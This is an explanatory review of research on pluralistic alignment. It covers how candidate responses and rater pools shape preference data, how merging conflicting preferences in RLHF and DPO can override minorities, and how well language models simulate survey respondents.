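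They trained two Llama models on these choices using supervised fine-tuning alone, supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, and supervised fine-tuning followed by group relative policy optimisation. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate the chosen responses. The same judge then compared each trained model's answers with the original model's. A win rate of 50% means training made no difference. The table gives the range across the two models and three training methods.

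| Target value | One model, independent | 21 models, independent | One model, negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 49–53% | 50–53% | 55–70% |
| Traditional | 49–62% | 53–59% | 70–83% |
| Self-expression | 43–68% | 50–63% | 64–96% |
| Survival | 47–58% | 60–65% | 74–88% |

Most win rates rose from near chance to between 70% and 90%. Prompting one model for responses with diverse values was more useful than sampling 21 models independently, because the 21 mostly favored the same values. Win rates rose least for secular-rational values, perhaps because the original models already expressed them. That can't be the whole explanation, since the models also leaned towards self-expression values, for which win rates rose a great deal.

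Zhang and colleagues also tried showing a model ten chosen responses in its prompt, without training it. This worked well only for self-expression. For survival values, the smaller Llama model won 43% of comparisons when shown negatively correlated examples, compared with 49% when shown PRISM's original responses. In the other 31 combinations of value, method and model, the new candidates beat both alternatives.

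Zhang and colleagues used the same judge to label the data and to score the results, which may seem circular. They reply that they were testing whether a model can learn the judge's preferences from a given set of candidate responses, and that this test works even if the judge sometimes misreads a value. The judge agreed with hand labels on 86% of 120 comparisons for the first dimension and 78% for the second. Their argument makes it convincing that independent sampling fails. It is less certain that the new method succeeds, because no religious or traditional person rated the trained models.

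The reinforcement learning results are also weaker because the penalty for moving away from the starting model varied between models. The researchers adjusted it because some models collapsed during training, and one group answered "no" to almost everything. They often used a weaker penalty with the negatively correlated candidates, which gave those models more freedom to change. Most of the DPO results don't have this problem, and they show the same pattern.

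### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used negatively correlated sampling to collect the Community Alignment dataset in 2025. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the five survey countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi. Each rater chose the best of four responses and continued the conversation for two to four turns. In the first turn, three of the responses were negatively correlated and one was a default response. In later turns, all four were negatively correlated. Raters explained their choice in 44% of comparisons.

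Raters wrote some of the prompts, and the rest came from a shared list. At least ten people judged the same responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how they disagreed. However, a model wrote the shared prompts under instructions to avoid politics, human rights, hate speech, and mental or emotional health. The dataset is therefore best at measuring disagreements about everyday matters. The instructions might have excluded the grieving user's message. Raters could raise religion or politics in their own prompts, but other raters would not have judged the same responses.

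The pool of raters also has gaps. In India, 69% of raters were men. People over 55 often struggled with the software and needed help by video call. All raters needed to know some English, because the instructions were in English and the researchers wanted explanations they could audit. A balanced subset of 2,215 people comes within ten percentage points of its targets for age, gender and ethnicity, but not education. About three-quarters of the Americans in this subset had finished college or another post-secondary course.

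Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, trained a small model on the English part of the data and found that it tended to fit the choices of education groups with few raters less well than average. Varied candidates let these raters express a preference, but ordinary training still gives more weight to groups that supply more comparisons, which may explain the poorer fit. The test used only 425 examples, so the figures for the smallest groups are rough.

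### Can the data tell people apart?

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) present the most direct challenge in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. They fitted a reward model with one part shared by everyone and an adjustment for each person. If people consistently favour different values, the adjustments should help predict choices the model hasn't seen.

They tried this on 200 English-language raters from Community Alignment. The median rater had supplied 225 pairs of responses. The shared part raised accuracy from 64% to 67%, and removing the personal adjustments changed it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The result on PRISM was similar. The method did work on invented raters with conflicting tastes, where predictions based on a rater's own preferences were 40 points more accurate than those based on someone else's.

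This doesn't contradict the training experiment, in which the GPT-4o judge applied one value to every choice. A person may choose one response for its values, another for its clarity and a third for its brevity. Varied candidates are necessary for learning people's values, but they may not be enough. The result also doesn't prove that the raters all wanted the same things. Eldagla and colleagues represented responses with the internal numbers of a single existing reward model, and those numbers may omit some of the differences that people care about. The invented preferences were easier to find because the researchers had defined them using the same numbers.

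Candidates can also differ in some respects but be alike in the one being studied. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined whether raters reward sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user who ought to be corrected. They first measured how far each response agreed with the user. In Community Alignment, 69.8% of pairs were equally agreeable, so the choice between them can't show whether raters like agreement. The chosen response was more agreeable in 15.8% of pairs and less agreeable in 14.3%, a gap of 1.5 percentage points. The gap was 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, an older Anthropic dataset, where only 39.6% of pairs were equally agreeable.

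Ties explain only part of the contrast. Among pairs that were not tied, raters chose the more agreeable response 52% of the time in Community Alignment and 59% in HH-RLHF. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the raters' instructions also matter. HH-RLHF's raters judged helpfulness as if they had made the request, while Community Alignment's raters followed their own values.

### Candidates that start from people

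Llama 3.3 70B wrote every candidate response in Community Alignment, so the dataset is limited to what one model produces when asked for diverse values. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with opinions people have already expressed, turning answers from a survey of 92 countries into synthetic preference data. The survey determines which values appear, but the scenarios are still synthetic.

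*CommunityBench* (2026) uses comments from the discussion site Reddit as the candidates. Its procedure favours comments relevant to the request but unlike those already in the set, then mixes popular with unpopular ones and positive with negative ones. This has much the same effect as negatively correlated sampling, but uses text that people posted. The procedure also rejects any comment whose similarity to another is 0.8 or more, which can discard real disagreement because two comments may use nearly the same words to take opposite sides. The candidates cover only the opinions of people who post on Reddit, so the pool of writers is unrepresentative, as a pool of raters can be.

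## What happens when conflicting preferences are merged

Even if the raters are representative and the candidate responses are varied, people's choices will conflict. Standard preference training merges those choices into one reward, which can turn a modest majority into near-unanimity and loses much of the information about how strongly people feel.

### From a majority to near-unanimity

The earlier example of a 60–40 split is one case of a general pattern. If the starting model is equally likely to give response A or response B, the exact solution to the training problem makes the odds of A

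(share preferring A ÷ share preferring B)^(1/β)

where β is the weight on the training penalty. The table shows how often the trained model gives A.

| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98.3% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 95% | 99.7% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Setting β to 1 would preserve the raters' split, but that split includes their mistakes. If 5% of raters pick a false answer by accident, the model would give that answer 5% of the time. A smaller β suppresses both mistakes and minority opinions, because the comparisons don't show which is which.

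The starting model also matters. If it gives A only 10% of the time, training on the same 60–40 split with β at 0.1 raises A to 87%. Real training only approximates the exact solution, so these figures indicate the direction of the shift but don't predict its size. Taking a majority vote before training, one of the methods that Ali and colleagues compared, strengthens the shift because it records a 60–40 split as unanimous.

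### Why choices hide strength of feeling

Suppose 100 people compare two responses, A and B, and the benefit of each response to each person is scored out of ten. A is worth 6 to 51 of them and 0 to the other 49, while B is worth 5 to everyone. B is better on average, by 5 points to 3.06, but if everyone always picks the response they prefer, A wins 51% of the comparisons and training favours it. The data would be identical if A were worth 10 to the 51 and 4 to the 49, but A would then be better on average, by 7.06 points to 5.

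*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from wealthy families. Most users would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students, so their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grants less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but poorer students lose information they may need to afford college.

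How consistently people choose can supply some of the missing information about how strong their preferences are. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people with a slight preference often pick the response they like less, while people with a strong preference almost never do. If rewards equal the benefits in the first version of the example, the 51 pick A 73% of the time and the 49 pick it less than 1% of the time. A then wins only 38% of the comparisons, so B ranks higher.

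Hesitation is a poor measure of differences between strong preferences, though. A five-point lead wins 99.3% of the time and a ten-point lead 99.995%, and these rates are hard to tell apart in practice. The formula also treats careless raters as indifferent, because both groups choose inconsistently.

### What a merged reward ranks first

Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out what a reward model learns when its input leaves out something that affects people's choices, such as who is choosing. They assume unlimited comparisons, with every pair of responses appearing equally often, and a reward model that can give any response any score. The learned rewards then rank responses in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others.

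The proof starts from the best-fitting scores. With these scores, each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, because otherwise raising or lowering its score would improve the fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the response that wins more often must have the higher score.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO follows the same ranking. Its example has three equally common types of people who want summaries of different lengths. The last row of this table adds how often each length wins if everyone always picks the length they prefer and ties are split evenly.

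| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Value to type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Value to type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average value | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Comparisons won | 42% | 67% | 42% |

Medium summaries have the lowest average value but the highest Borda count, a result Shirali and colleagues call "mediocrity promotion". They still come first if people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, winning 50.3% of comparisons against 49.8% for the next highest. A developer might still want medium summaries, since medium is the only length that all three types value.

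The Borda count also depends on which other responses raters see. In another of their examples, two equally common types value response 1 at 6 and 3, response 2 at 1 and 9, and response 3 at 4 and 4. Response 2 has the highest average. DPO ranks it above response 1 when response 3 makes up 2% of the candidates, but reverses the order when response 3 makes up 4%. The choice of candidates therefore affects how a model ranks the opinions they include, as well as which opinions are missing.

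To test this on real opinions, Shirali and colleagues took a Pew question that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else from each group's answers. The Borda count ranked the third of the four options first, although each group ranked it second or third. The average reward ranked "not at all likely" first. A moderate change in how often each option appeared as an alternative changed the Borda winner. The researchers selected the question, but found similar discrepancies in other Pew surveys.

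Merging is less harmful when disagreement is only noise around a shared ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda count and the average value rank responses in the same order if hidden differences add random noise to each response's value, drawn from the same distribution for every response. They also point out that Borda elections reward tactical voting, because a rater who wants A to beat B can vote against B in every comparison, even when B is the better response.

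### How much average benefit merging can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible damage with a quantity called distortion:

distortion = (best achievable average benefit) ÷ (average benefit of the trained model)

A method's distortion is this ratio in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that the method could leave people with half the average benefit they might have had. Gölz and colleagues put each person's benefit from a response on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that people choose by their own Bradley–Terry formula, with rewards equal to their benefits multiplied by s. The larger s is, the more reliably people choose the response that benefits them more. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

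(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

when there are many possible responses. Collecting comparisons from more people doesn't help.

Suppose s is 5. Response A is worth 1 to a minority, a fifth of the population, and 0 to the majority. Every other response is worth 0 to the minority and 0.1 to the majority. When A is compared with another response, the minority choose A almost every time, and the majority choose it 38% of the time because their preference against it is weak. A therefore wins about 50% of its comparisons, as does every other response. A developer who sees only the totals can't distinguish A from the others, although its average benefit is 0.2 and theirs is 0.08. The ratio is 2.5, close to the limit of 2.53.

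| s | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF with no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

RLHF can do much worse when the penalty keeps the model near its starting point. Suppose the penalty effectively limits the model to responses A and B, but nearly all the comparisons are between one of these and a third response, C, which most people like best. A has some value to the majority, while B has value only to a tiny minority who strongly prefer it to C. B can then beat C slightly more often than A does, earn the higher reward and become the model's answer, even though A is far better on average. In cases like this, the distortion grows exponentially with s.

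This example depends on comparison data that differ greatly from the model's own responses, and Gölz and colleagues leave open whether such losses can occur when the two match. They also show that RLHF's distortion has no upper limit for some ways of choosing the two candidate responses together instead of independently. Negatively correlated sampling, the method behind Community Alignment, chooses candidates together. Nobody has shown that it causes such a loss, but the guarantees for independent sampling don't cover it.

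Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) achieves the lowest possible distortion, with or without a penalty. It looks for a mix of responses that no other permitted mix beats in more than half of comparisons. The proof uses straight lines as upper and lower bounds on the curve that links benefit to choices. Because NLHF's mix wins at least half of its comparisons with the best possible mix, these bounds limit how far its average benefit can fall below that of the best mix.

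Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) favors the responses people prefer on average and does not protect minority preferences. If 60% of annotators prefer response A and 40% prefer response B, with no other responses and no penalty, NLHF would give A every time because A wins most comparisons.

### How many comparisons each person must make

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study what happens when each person compares the same two responses several times. In the previous example, the fifth of people who value A would pick it nearly every time, while the others' choices would vary, which would reveal who cares more.

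They prove that one comparison per person isn't enough, and that the number needed per person grows with log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap in average benefit that the developer wants to detect. Halving the gap adds a fixed number of comparisons per person. With a simpler method that averages an estimate for each person, halving the gap would quadruple the number. The lower bound holds because, if p is each person's chance of picking A, d answers per person reveal only the population averages of p, p² and so on up to p^d. Two populations can share all these averages and still differ on which response is better.

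One of their methods scores W wins in d comparisons as

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/W) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − W))

where a bracket counts as zero if there were no wins or no losses. With three comparisons, a person who picks A twice contributes 0.5 and one who picks it every time contributes 1.83. Another method varies the number of comparisons at random, and in simulations it used between 1 and 2.24 per person on average.

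These results assume that a person's repeated answers are independent. People who remember their first answer would probably repeat it, making a slight preference look like a strong one. Public datasets would also have to change a great deal to provide repeated answers. The Chatbot Arena data that Aiyer and Shao cite has 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three each on average, and those votes were not repeats of one comparison.

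More comparisons help only if the training method keeps track of who made them. Gölz and colleagues show that the same lower limit on distortion applies to RLHF and NLHF however many comparisons each person makes. Shirali and colleagues offer a correction to DPO that pairs each comparison with another by the same person. They also propose a training loss for data in which every type of person judges each pair. This loss leads to the right model but uses only the pairs on which all types agree, and they prove that no direct method of this kind can use the rest.

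Raters could instead give more informative answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) summarises research by Chidambaram and colleagues, who argue that two-way choices can mix subgroups' preferences so that no analysis can separate them without further information. This is a reason to offer a third option. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) adds that forcing a choice can make ties look like lasting disagreement. Ratings on a scale provide even more information, because fitting a model to them by least squares recovers the average directly. That works only if people use the scale in the same way, which PRISM's participants may not have done.

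### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove what they call an impossibility result about groups with different preferences. They assume a fixed set of groups and a reward that is a weighted sum of a response's features. A reward fitted to everyone's choices then reproduces the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by how much feedback each group gives. Suppose that 90% of a small group prefers A, that 30% of everyone else does, and that the small group supplies a fifth of the feedback. The merged figure is

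0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30% = 42%

which is 48 points from the small group's view and 12 points from everyone else's. The proof turns this gap in preferences into a gap in rewards, and then into a minimum loss for the group when a model trains on the merged reward. The loss is larger for groups that are smaller or more distinctive. The theorem shows that one reward can't match every group, but one model might still serve them all tolerably well.

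Their remedy is to train for whichever group is worst off. At each step, the algorithm calculates every group's average reward from the current model and updates the model to raise the lowest one. The objective is

maximise (lowest average reward of any group) − β × (divergence from the starting model)

This needs a separate reward model for each group. When nobody has labelled the groups, Chakraborty and colleagues learn a mixture of reward models in three steps:

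1. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with that many reward models.
2. The algorithm assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices.
3. It retrains each reward model on the raters assigned to it, then repeats the last two steps until the assignments settle.

They tested this with 60 training raters simulated by GPT-4, half with each of two sets of preferences. The algorithm sorted every rater correctly within four rounds. They also showed that a single reward can predict a minority's choices poorly. When the groups were equal in size, it predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, it predicted 72% of the first group's choices but only 42% of the second's, which is worse than guessing.

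They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model and measured how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained model's answers over the original model's. These rates are averages over three pairs of groups, where B is the minority if the sizes differ.

| Training | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Single reward, A twice as large | 56.3% | 48.2% |
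| Single reward, A six times as large | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Single reward, A ten times as large | 55.0% | 45.4% |

Max-min training did not make results worse for the majority here. The fairest comparison is with the equal groups, because Chakraborty and colleagues describe learning the mixture from groups of equal size. In that comparison, group B gains only four points, on tests of 50 prompts each. Some of the preferences were also compatible. In a smaller experiment, 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones, and a review can be both.

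Max-min training can leave the majority much worse off when groups want opposite things. Suppose 95% of people value option A at 10 and the rest value it at 2, while everyone values option B at 3. Max-min training chooses B because it raises the minority from 2 to 3, although the average falls from 9.6 to 3. Larger groups get no extra weight, so whoever defines the groups has great influence. Splitting off a few people with unusual tastes could change the result for everyone.

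Another, more technical objection is that choices reveal only the differences between a group's rewards, not their level, so they can't show which group is worst off. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted average of the groups' rewards avoids this ambiguity. A developer could fix a zero point, for example by counting each group's gain over the starting model, but that would be a value judgment that can't be derived from the data.

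Identifying groups of raters without labels also requires several choices from each rater and preferences that fall into distinct types. The simulated raters were designed to have such preferences, but real raters may not. Eldagla and colleagues found that adjusting a reward model to each person hardly improved its predictions.

### Learning a range of rewards

Distributional preference learning, the remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, needs neither group labels nor the identity of the raters. The reward model gives each response a distribution of scores instead of a single one. In the simplest version, it puts out a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the chance that A beats B is

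Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ converts a distance measured in standard deviations into a probability. Training makes the raters' choices as probable as possible. A response that people disagree about should get a large σ.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. They gave the reward model no labels showing which instructions a rater had followed, but the method still detected the conflict. The responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data alone and 77% for the harmlessness data alone, but only 53% for the two together.

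The researchers then ranked responses by the 1st percentile of each response's score distribution, so that a response did well only if almost no one would object to it. They tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer for 25% of these prompts. The best distributional version reduced this to 13%, while its accuracy in judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. Without the cautious ranking, it preferred the harmful answer for 32% of the prompts.

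Nobody has to define groups, but the developer decides how much caution to apply. Caution works against majorities who like something that others strongly dislike. If most people want a frank answer about religion and a few find it offensive, the cautious ranking will favour a blander answer. Such caution may be sensible for dangerous requests, but it would narrow the range of opinions a model expresses. The experiment also used two sets of instructions rather than groups of people, and it tested the reward models without training a chatbot on them.

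### Giving groups different answers

The groups do not have to compromise if they can receive different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) takes this approach with possibly overlapping groups that the developer lists in advance. Its algorithm keeps a mix of responses for each group and gives each person a weighted blend of the mixes for all the groups they belong to. After a person makes a comparison, the algorithm updates the mixes for all those groups.

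With enough data, every group gets the same guarantee that NLHF gives the population as a whole, even if each person makes only one comparison. The amount of data needed depends on the size of the smallest group. A group that makes up 1% of the population needs about ten times as many comparisons in total as one that makes up 10%.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They simulated one comparison per person from the ratings and measured distortion for six groups, including the whole sample, parents and people who work from home. With the algorithm, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 with NLHF and 1.12 with picking a coffee at random. Training one policy for everyone raised average satisfaction but left several groups worse off than picking at random would have. This is rare evidence from real people's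 ratings that merging preferences can harm groups.

The new method had lower distortion than NLHF in every group and in the whole sample, so the majority was no worse off. But the system has to know which groups each user belongs to, and the researchers chose the groups partly by looking at a reserved portion of the ratings. The benefit also depends on how much a group's members agree. Distortion approaches 1 when they share a favourite, but if group membership doesn't predict preferences, the worst-case guarantee is no better than for the population as a whole. In the study by Ali and colleagues, a person's sex was a weak predictor of how they would rate a response. Group Preference Optimization, which learns a group's preferences from survey answers, also depends on group membership being predictive.

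Modular Pluralism keeps communities' views separate by giving each community its own model and summarising what the models write. The developer chooses the communities, and any community without a model is not represented. The user sees several views, so the majority's view still appears but takes up less of the answer.

A developer who instead wants a single distribution of answers must also decide how much weight to give each group. In the two-group example above, weighting the groups by size gives 42% support for A, but weighting them equally gives 60%, a majority.

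Running several models for each question is also slow, which is one reason that *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* trains a single model to list perspectives. The training uses group relative policy optimisation, one of the methods that Ali and colleagues tried, with a reward in three parts:

- **Coverage** is the fraction of a reference list of perspectives that the answer includes. Each perspective in the answer can match only one on the list.
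- **Uniqueness** is the fraction of perspectives in the answer that remain after merging near-duplicates.
- **Format** is a small bonus for setting out the perspectives and a summary correctly.

After training, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 46.7 on an automated test of coverage, compared with 27.2 when the same model was instead prompted to list perspectives. The trained model also scored 19% higher than Modular Pluralism in relative terms, although its own developers made this comparison.

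Every perspective on the reference list counts equally, so a view held by 1% of people earns as much reward as one held by 60%. The reward also doesn't penalize inventing a distinct view that nobody holds. The reference lists come from ValuePrism, a dataset of perspectives that a model generated and people later reviewed, so the reward measures coverage of model-generated guesses about what people might believe.

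## Language models as substitutes for survey respondents

Surveys are the easiest place to check a model's guesses about what people believe, because researchers can compare the guesses with real answers. In silicon sampling, a researcher analyses the answers of many synthetic respondents as if they came from an ordinary poll. Market research companies already offer panels of these respondents. Silicon sampling is attractive for pluralistic alignment because a model might supply the opinions of groups missing from the rater pool.

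### From traits to a simulated sample

Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, simulated the 2,012 people in Singapore who had answered the World Values Survey. A study of this kind has five steps:

1. The researcher chooses the traits that define each simulated person. Lam and colleagues copied 14 traits from each real respondent, including age, sex, home language, education, job, religion and ethnicity.
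2. A template turns the traits into a persona prompt. In Singapore, the prompt set the scene in 2020, announced a visit from a survey researcher, and then described the respondent as "you".
3. The model answers the survey's questions by choosing from numbered options.
4. The researcher repeats the process, because a model's answers vary from run to run. Lam and colleagues simulated each person 30 times, which gave 60,360 synthetic respondents.
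5. The researcher weights the answers if the personas do not match the population, as with an unbalanced pool of raters. Personas copied from a representative sample already have roughly the right proportions.

The Singapore simulation cost about $302, or half a cent per synthetic respondent, using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with all the questions in one prompt. PRISM's organisers paid each human participant £10.50, though for a longer task. Most researchers ask only one or a few questions per prompt, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. When Lam and colleagues tried this, the simulation cost twice as much, took more than six times as long, and gave answers that were no closer to the real ones.

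### The first results

The method dates from 2023, when Argyle and colleagues published *Out of One, Many*. They gave GPT-3 the traits of participants in the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running survey of voters, and compared the simulated votes with the real ones. *Tastes without distinction* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mitt Romney's share of the 2012 vote was 39.1% among the simulated respondents and 40.4% among the real ones.

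*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) reports a correlation between simulated and real votes of 0.90 to 0.94 overall, but only about 0.02 among political independents in 2020. The personas included party identification, which makes most Americans' votes easy to guess. The model was of little use for voters whose party identification didn't already indicate their choice.

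Bisbee and colleagues challenged the method in 2024, using ChatGPT to simulate "feeling thermometer" scores, which record how warmly ANES respondents feel towards something. Every simulated average fell within one standard deviation of the real one, but that is a loose test, and the simulated scores varied too little. The relationships between people's traits and their feelings differed significantly from those in the human data in 48% of cases, and 32% of those pointed the opposite way.

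### Comparing whole respondents

A silicon sample can match the share of people who give each answer even if none of its simulated respondents combines answers the way a real person does. Suppose half of a city's residents want both more car-free streets and higher parking fees, and the other half want neither. In a simulated version of the city, half want only the streets and half want only the fees. Support for each policy is 50% in both cities, but no simulated resident has the same pair of views as any real resident.

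Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, propose a measure of this failure called the respondent coverage gap (RCG). They treat each respondent's full set of answers as a point. The distance between two respondents is the average difference between their answers, so on yes-or-no questions it is the share of questions they answer differently. The calculation then has three steps:

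1. For every person in the human sample H, find the distance to the most similar synthetic respondent in the generated sample G. Take the 95th percentile of these distances, which is the distance that only the worst-covered 5% of people exceed.
2. Do the same with the most similar *other person* in the human sample.
3. Divide the first figure by the second:

RCG = d₉₅(H → G) / d₉₅(H → H)

If, in a survey of 100 yes-or-no questions, 95% of people have a human neighbour who differs from them on at most 20 answers, but that limit must rise to 25 for 95% to have a synthetic neighbour, the gap is 25/20 = 1.25. A fresh human sample of the same size should score about 1, and Kumagae and Kaneko got 1.00 when they checked this on both of their surveys.

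Kumagae and Kaneko used 100 questions each from the American part of the World Values Survey (2,594 people) and the 2024 ANES (5,453 people). They defined 730 cells in the first survey and 603 in the second, each containing at least 100 people and defined by up to eight traits. Six models each generated 100 respondents per cell. Each simulated respondent answered one question at a time, with up to three of its earlier answers in the prompt.

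The table compares the language models with three purely statistical methods. Independent draws pick the answer to each question at random in the human proportions, independently of the answers to other questions. The latent class model divides people into two types, each with its own answer proportions. The Gaussian copula reproduces the human proportions and how strongly the answers to each pair of questions are correlated. "Corrected" means that Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted the language model's answers to match the human proportions on every question.

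| Source of respondents | World Values Survey | Corrected | ANES | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 1.27 | 1.15 | 1.37 | 1.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.22 | 1.13 | 1.35 | 1.18 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1.27 | 1.15 | 1.35 | 1.22 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.20 | 1.14 | 1.33 | 1.19 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.27 | 1.14 | 1.35 | 1.20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.28 | 1.15 | 1.28 | 1.20 |
| Independent draws | 1.16 | – | 1.25 | – |
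| Latent class model | 1.11 | – | 1.14 | – |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | – | 1.09 | – |

Every model did worse than independent draws, which treat a person's views on abortion and religion as unrelated. But the comparison favors the statistical methods, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same people they then used for scoring, while the models were given only the traits. A researcher without survey data could not use the statistical methods, but these methods show how much coverage is possible when human answers are available.

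The corrected scores separate errors in the models' answer shares from errors in how they combine opinions. With the right answer shares, the models covered people slightly better than independent draws did, so their answers contain some information about which opinions go together. They still did worse than the copula, which needs only the answer shares and a table of correlations between pairs of questions.

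More computing power helped only a little. Kumagae and Kaneko tried the larger GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on some of the cells. Both did better than their smaller counterparts on ANES, where they scored about the same as independent draws, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better than its smaller counterpart on the World Values Survey. Including all of a respondent's earlier answers in the prompt narrowed the gap for every model on both surveys. No model beat the copula in any setting.

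A larger set of synthetic respondents is more likely to include someone similar to any given person. But with 10,000 synthetic respondents for every 100 real ones, three open models still scored between 1.09 and 1.13 on the World Values Survey, while independent draws reached 1.00. If the trend continued, these models would need at least 500,000 respondents per cell.

Older measures do not detect whether simulated respondents combine views the way real people do. The correlation test that Williams and colleagues used compares group averages, so answers drawn independently for each question got a nearly perfect score. Kumagae and Kaneko prove that shuffling each question's answers among the members of a group leaves the test score unchanged, even though the shuffling breaks up every individual's combination of views.

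### Too little variety, and people who don't exist

A high coverage gap can arise in two ways. The synthetic respondents may cluster around a few typical profiles and leave unusual people without a match, or they may hold combinations of views far from those of anyone in the human sample. Kumagae and Kaneko distinguish the two by reversing the measurement to find the nearest human to each synthetic respondent. They divide the 95th percentile of those distances by the same human figure as before. A result below 1 alongside a high coverage gap indicates clustering, and a result above 1 indicates unrealistic combinations.

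Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.72 on the World Values Survey, a clear case of clustering. On ANES, Qwen3.5 9B, GPT-5.4 nano and gpt-oss-20b scored between 1.14 and 1.21, so some of their simulated respondents were unlike any real voter in the sample. Kumagae and Kaneko connect these patterns to a 2025 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, in which Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson warned that models used in place of human participants can "flatten" and "misportray" identity groups. Flattening erases disagreements within a group, such as those among Muslims or older women, while misportrayal gives members of a group views they don't hold.

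Flattening was severe in the Singapore study. Averaged over 27 questions on immigration and ethics, the standard deviation of the simulated answers was less than a quarter of the real one. On theft, bribery, domestic violence and four other wrongs, almost every synthetic respondent chose the lowest point on a ten-point scale, "never justifiable". Real people's answers varied more. For claiming benefits they weren't entitled to, their average was 2.5, with a standard deviation of 2.2. The simulation did better on homosexuality, preserving about two-thirds of the real spread. A lack of varied personas can't explain the uniformity, because Lam and colleagues based them on the traits of 2,012 real people.

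Ma and colleagues found unrealistic combinations in a study of musical taste. They used GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 to simulate 9,249 Americans who had said in 2012 which of 17 genres they liked. The real respondents liked 24% of the genres on average, and the simulated ones liked between 40% and 46%. Among the respondents simulated by GPT-4.1, 82% liked folk music, compared with 19% of the real ones.

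The simulated associations between tastes were also wrong. Across all 136 pairs of genres, they were almost unrelated to the human ones (a correlation of 0.06). On a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, the association between blues and classic rock was 0.40 among people but 0.04 in the simulation, while that between hip-hop and bluegrass was 0.07 among people but 0.61 in the simulation. The average strength of the simulated associations was nearly right, at 0.25 compared with 0.26 among people, so the average alone would have hidden the problem.

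### Exaggerated groups and over-determined answers

People often worry that models will blur the differences between groups, but Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found the reverse. They asked two Claude and two Llama models to answer as respondents to the General Social Survey, which covers American attitudes, and to the World Values Survey in 63 countries. They then calculated how much of the variation in answers each trait explained:

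η² = (variation between groups) / (total variation)

The share of variation in answers explained by a group trait ranges from 0, when the trait doesn't help predict someone's answer, to 1, when it predicts the answer exactly. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the simulated answers. For attitudes to gender roles, the share was about 10% in the real answers and between 60% and 69% in the simulated ones. The models exaggerated the link between trait and answer at least somewhat for nearly every combination of question and trait, and the larger models did so at least as much as the smallest.

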